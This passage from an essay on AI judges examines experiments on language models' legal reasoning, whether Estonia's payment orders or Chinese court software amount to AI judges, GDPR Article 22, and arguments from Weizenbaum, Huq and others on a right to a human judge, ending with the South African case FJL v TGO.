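Raina and colleagues call the model's analysis "substantively shallow", which is hard to reconcile with average marks of around 4 out of 5. Their better evidence is a close reading of one case, about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners in Türkiye. The model wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful, which would have settled the case, but it went on to the next step without making that finding. It also gave weight to a Turkish ruling that a higher court had overturned. On necessity, it left out the practical point that persuaded the Strasbourg court, that prison staff cannot reasonably check masses of loose pages for hidden messages. The model did have less information, since it was not given the fact that both sides agreed the interference had a legal basis.

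These results roughly test Bhorat's view that programs would handle formal interpretation well and moral judgment badly. As he would have expected, the students found the most serious shortcomings in the fourth step, where the court weighs free expression against other interests. But when the model had no instructions, it left out the second step more often than any other, in about one case in ten. That step, where the court decides whether the law allowed the interference, is the most formal of the four.

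The researchers also used three other language models to mark the same work. The models' marks agreed with one another more than the students' did, but for thoroughness they correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). A court that used one model to check another's rulings could therefore find that the two agreed and still have little idea what a trained lawyer would think of the rulings.

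Both experiments started from facts that human judges had already established. Establishing the facts is much of a trial court's work. The judge or jury has to decide which witness to believe, whether a document is genuine and what is missing from the file. Neither the 2016 program nor GPT-5.4 was tested on this, so the experiments provide little evidence about the lower courts, where Bhorat expected AI to take over first.

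## Courts that let a program decide, and the right to a human judge

Bhorat expected AI to replace judges in lower courts first, but neither of his essays names a court where this had happened. The nearest examples are in his *Noema* essay, which describes American public agencies covered in Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. The programs at these agencies had different amounts of power. Indiana's automated system for welfare claims cut people off for small mistakes in their paperwork. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores reports of child neglect, but staff can overrule it when they decide which families to investigate. Bhorat doesn't object to automation that makes renewing a driver's licence less painful. A court ruling is much more serious, and reports conflict on whether any country has let a program make one.

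### Estonia's payment orders

Estonia is the usual example of an AI judge. The story goes back to a March 2019 article in *Wired*, which reported that the government was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Estonia had piloted one, and *The Nation* reported in April 2026 that AI judges were handling small claims there. But the *Harvard Undergraduate Law Review* found that the system did not seem to have materialised.

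In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice calls the *Wired* article misleading and says the country's public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry would have commissioned any robot judge, so its denial outweighs the magazine reports. The denial doesn't rule out a later change of mind, but according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), Estonian courts as of March 2026 used AI mainly for support tasks such as transcription and translation.

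Estonia has, however, automated payment orders, a process that is easy to mistake for a robot judge. A creditor owed up to €8,000 can apply online for an order. A program prepares it from the information the parties supply, and the system issues it automatically. Staff at one county court check that the case belongs there and that the debtor has received the documents. The order can then be enforced like a judgment. In 2022 the ministry said these applications made up around half of all civil cases.

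This system comes close to being an AI judge, but it does not resolve disputes. A debtor who objects can have the claim heard in ordinary proceedings, so the program's orders stand only where nobody has contested the debt. The main danger is that a debtor with a good defence ignores or misunderstands the papers. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice also notes that the official description of the procedure contains no express notice to the parties that the initial decision is semi-automated. Bhorat's right to know would require such a notice.

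In 2020 Villu Kõve, the chief justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, would not rule out having AI handle standard matters from beginning to end if they involved no discretion, with people stepping in only for disputes or appeals. Under the courts' more cautious development plan for 2024 to 2030, AI would manage simpler procedures and help draft decisions, while judges would keep final responsibility.

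### What Chinese courts automate

China has automated much more of the work that surrounds a ruling. *JudgeGPT* (2026), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, covers Chinese software that finds similar past cases and drafts judgments. Chinese courts also use speech recognition to transcribe hearings. The Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* says such tools have "arguably" cut the average length of a trial by 30 per cent. Even if that figure is right, it measures how fast the courts work and doesn't show who decides the cases.

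The Nation reports a Chinese claim that AI decides millions of cases a year. If that means rulings without a judge, it contradicts rules that China's Supreme People's Court issued in December 2022. Those rules bar AI from making decisions in place of judges, however far the technology advances, and allow its output to be used only for reference. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review also found that people in China still oversee all final decisions. The claim more likely refers to cases that software handled at some stage. In 2019, for instance, the news agency AFP reported that a court service on the messaging app WeChat had handled over three million "legal cases or other judicial procedures", a category that could include many steps short of a ruling.

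The formal rule doesn't settle how free Chinese judges are to disagree with the software. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2022 that judges had to consult it in every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. That gives a judge with a heavy caseload a reason to agree that is unrelated to the merits. This pressure suits a system whose leaders supervise judges centrally and want similar cases to end the same way everywhere. Common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, rely more on opposing lawyers to expose mistakes in individual cases.

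### Whether AI moved up from the lower courts

Bhorat's forecast that AI would work its way up the judicial hierarchy has not held for decision support. Kevin Newsom, the American judge who asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", sits on a federal appeals court, one level below the Supreme Court. Brazil's highest court announced a program called Victor in 2018 to help sort incoming appeals. According to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, law clerks in two American trial courts used language models for research that nobody checked, which led to errors in the judges' orders.

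Judges at every level can use a chatbot on their own computers, so chatbots did not have to spread from lower courts to higher ones. Courts tend to build their own systems where they have a backlog, and supreme courts can have backlogs too.

Bhorat's forecast looks better on replacement, but only because there is so little evidence. The Estonian payment orders are at the bottom of the court system, as he would have expected. But fixed rules produce them, and he would have called that an algorithm, whereas his forecast was about AI. By his definitions, AI had not begun to replace judges in either country by early 2026, and Estonia's plans to 2030 do not include it.

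### Weizenbaum's argument from dignity

The slow progress might only reflect the limits of the technology, but Bhorat also reports Joseph Weizenbaum's argument that machines should not judge even if they can. Weizenbaum was a German-American computer scientist who in the 1960s wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it.

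In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in a legal case, but objected that it would do so on a basis no human being should accept, because it has not lived a human life. G'sell (2021), in *AI Judges*, stresses Weizenbaum's view that machines lack compassion and wisdom. In openDemocracy, Bhorat instead emphasises that being judged by a machine would alienate and devalue people.

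A machine that reliably made wise decisions would overcome the objection that machines lack wisdom, but not the objection that people are owed judgment by someone who can understand what a prison sentence or the loss of a child means.

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, replied that women and members of minorities might prefer to take their chances with an impartial computer. This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that human judges treat people with respect, since a defendant whose bail hearing lasts five minutes may get very little. But it shows only that human judges often fail to provide what Weizenbaum valued, which is also a reason to give them more time or to choose better judges. And the computer would have to be impartial, which a program trained on the decisions of prejudiced judges would not be.

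If Bhorat accepts Weizenbaum's argument, it is hard to see how he can let AI replace judges in lower courts. The argument is about how a court treats a person, and most people who go to court never get past the lowest level. Appeal courts often decide points of law from papers that lawyers have prepared, and the parties may not speak at all. If dignity requires a human judge anywhere, it requires one at trial, where someone gives evidence and a judge decides whether to believe them.

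A right of appeal to a human partly answers this. But an appeal costs money and takes time, and a tenant who has already been evicted may not have either. Dividing cases by what is at stake would work better. A company that sues another company over an unpaid invoice has no dignity to protect, and a person who does not dispute a phone bill loses little when a program issues the order. A custody case should go to a human judge, even in the lowest court. Estonia's payment orders roughly follow this division, since contested claims leave the automated procedure.

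### The European rule on automated decisions

Bhorat's other evidence of resistance to AI judges is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Bhorat wrote in 2017 that suspicion of AI judges had helped bring about the regulation. That is doubtful, because the EU already had a similar rule in its 1995 data protection directive, and the GDPR's preamble gives online credit applications and recruitment as examples of such decisions.

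An older French law, from 1978, barred judges from basing a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on automated profiling of their personality.

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may make a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. The exception for national law matters most for courts, because it would let a parliament create an AI judge for small claims as long as the statute included suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 is therefore much weaker than a right to a human judge, although Bhorat calls it perhaps the most sophisticated rights-based treatment of the problem.

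The word "solely" weakens the rule further, because an official's glance at each result might seem enough to take a decision outside it. European data protection authorities have said that token involvement does not count, and that the person reviewing the decision must have the authority to change it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract.

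The same reasoning could apply to a judge who draws strongly on a program's draft, at least in civil cases, since criminal cases come under a separate EU directive. A test of reliance suits courts better than asking who signed the ruling, but somebody would have to find out how strongly the judge relied on the draft.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, regulates AI systems as products. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the Act classifies most AI systems for the administration of justice as high-risk, which subjects them to strict obligations but does not ban them. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but should not replace them. A preamble guides how courts interpret a law but is not binding by itself.

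### Better decisions or human ones

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks a general right to a human decision is a mistake. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers several possible grounds for such a right and finds that none justifies it. One is accuracy, but machines are sometimes more accurate than people. Another is that people want to take part in the decision and hear reasons for it, or want the state to treat them as individuals. He also considers harm to people outside the case.

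Huq would replace the right to a human judge with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In the narrow statistical sense, a bail score is well calibrated if the predicted risk matches how often defendants with that score are rearrested. Huq also wants this right to cover privacy, discrimination and fair procedure.

Huq's argument works best for decisions that depend on a prediction, such as bail. Nobody can calibrate a ruling on what a contract means or whether a punishment is cruel, because no later event shows whether the judge was right. Huq accepts that predictive tools have technical limits, and much of a judge's work falls outside those limits.

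In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) proposes a right to demand automation where studies have found it to be the safest or most consistent option, and a duty to provide it. She points out that hundreds of bills and reports would restrict AI, while almost none would require it in such cases. Bhorat's opposing right, to be free from automation, is qualified, so the two could coexist in principle. They would conflict if a defendant wanted a human judge in a court where the program had the better record.

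Another argument for automation is political and does not depend on accuracy. An official with discretion has power over people who need a favourable decision, and they may have to please that official to get one. A program that applies the same published rules to everyone removes this dependence, but it leaves power with whoever writes the rules, as when officials in New Jersey asked for more offences to count as violent. Still, a rule that applies to everyone is easier to see and oppose than one judge's habits, provided people can read it, which they can't if it is inside a language model.

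Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, make an argument for human judges that would hold even if machines became more accurate. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, quotes their principle of "role-reversibility", by which those who exercise judgment should be "vulnerable, reciprocally, to its processes and effects". A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day stand trial for theft under the same law. A program cannot go to prison, so it is not subject to the law it applies. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

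They apply the idea mainly to juries, where it is more convincing. A well-paid judge can in theory be evicted just as her tenant litigant can, but neither expects the judge to be. Judges also decide many cases that could never involve them, as when a man rules on a dispute over maternity pay. Defenders can answer that equal standing under the law matters even if the risk is unequal. But the principle would then be about citizenship and would apply to parking fines as much as to murder trials, which leaves no room for Bhorat's concession about lower courts.

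Bhorat's own political argument in *Noema* also applies better to juries than to judges. He thinks automating decisions moves deliberation further from ordinary people, who need the practice to become good citizens, and jury service gives them some. When a professional judge decides a case alone, ordinary people are not deliberating anyway, so they would lose no practice if the judge were replaced. Bhorat's demand for ways to challenge automated decisions applies to juries and judges alike. He mentions British proposals for an ombudsman who would hear complaints about algorithms. Courts already have something similar in appeals, though an ombudsman would probably be cheaper to use.

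### How fair people find an AI judge

Many objections to AI judges assume that the public would see them as unfair. This matters because people who think a court is fair are more likely to obey it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested the assumption in two experiments. Participants did rate proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge, a difference the researchers call the "human-AI fairness gap".

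The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. In some circumstances participants saw the AI court as no less fair than the human one. They mostly doubted that the AI judge would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly. They worried less about whether the parties could have their say or the judge would understand their point of view.

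This supports Huq more than Weizenbaum. If people mistrust AI judges mainly because they expect mistakes, the mistrust could fade as the programs improve. But the participants were judging imagined cases, and someone about to lose their home might care more about being understood. A court that wanted to look fairer could also keep its human judges and have them hold hearings and explain their decisions clearly. And the experiments measured what people think is fair, but if Weizenbaum was right, a machine could wrong a litigant who was satisfied with it.

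### FJL v TGO

Judge Opperman, who wrote a separate concurring judgment in the South African appeal *FJL v TGO*, considered what should follow if a machine had really decided a case. The judgment under appeal contained a fictitious reference. According to Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, Opperman thought the most plausible explanation was that AI had invented it, but made no finding on how the errors had arisen.

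Opperman "would not have hesitated" to find a breach of section 34 of the Constitution if the evidence had shown that "the true decision maker was a machine". That section gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent and impartial tribunal. Opperman reasoned that a judge who hands the decision to a robot breaks the oath of office and denies the party a hearing by a court in the sense the Constitution intends.

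On this view, the quality of the machine's decision doesn't matter, so Huq's alternative would not satisfy section 34. The reasoning applies to courts at any level. Its legal weight is limited because Opperman was describing a breach that had not been proved. It also concerns a judge who secretly hands the decision to a machine. If a parliament openly set up an AI tribunal for small claims, no judge would be breaking an oath, and a court would have to decide whether a program can be an "independent and impartial tribunal".

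The case also shows that violations of the right can be hard to detect. An invented reference is good evidence that a chatbot wrote part of a judgment, but it doesn't establish who made the decision, since a judge can reach a conclusion and then ask a chatbot to write it up. As chatbots make fewer mistakes, even this evidence will disappear. Unless judges have to disclose how they used AI, a litigant could be denied a human judge without ever knowing it.
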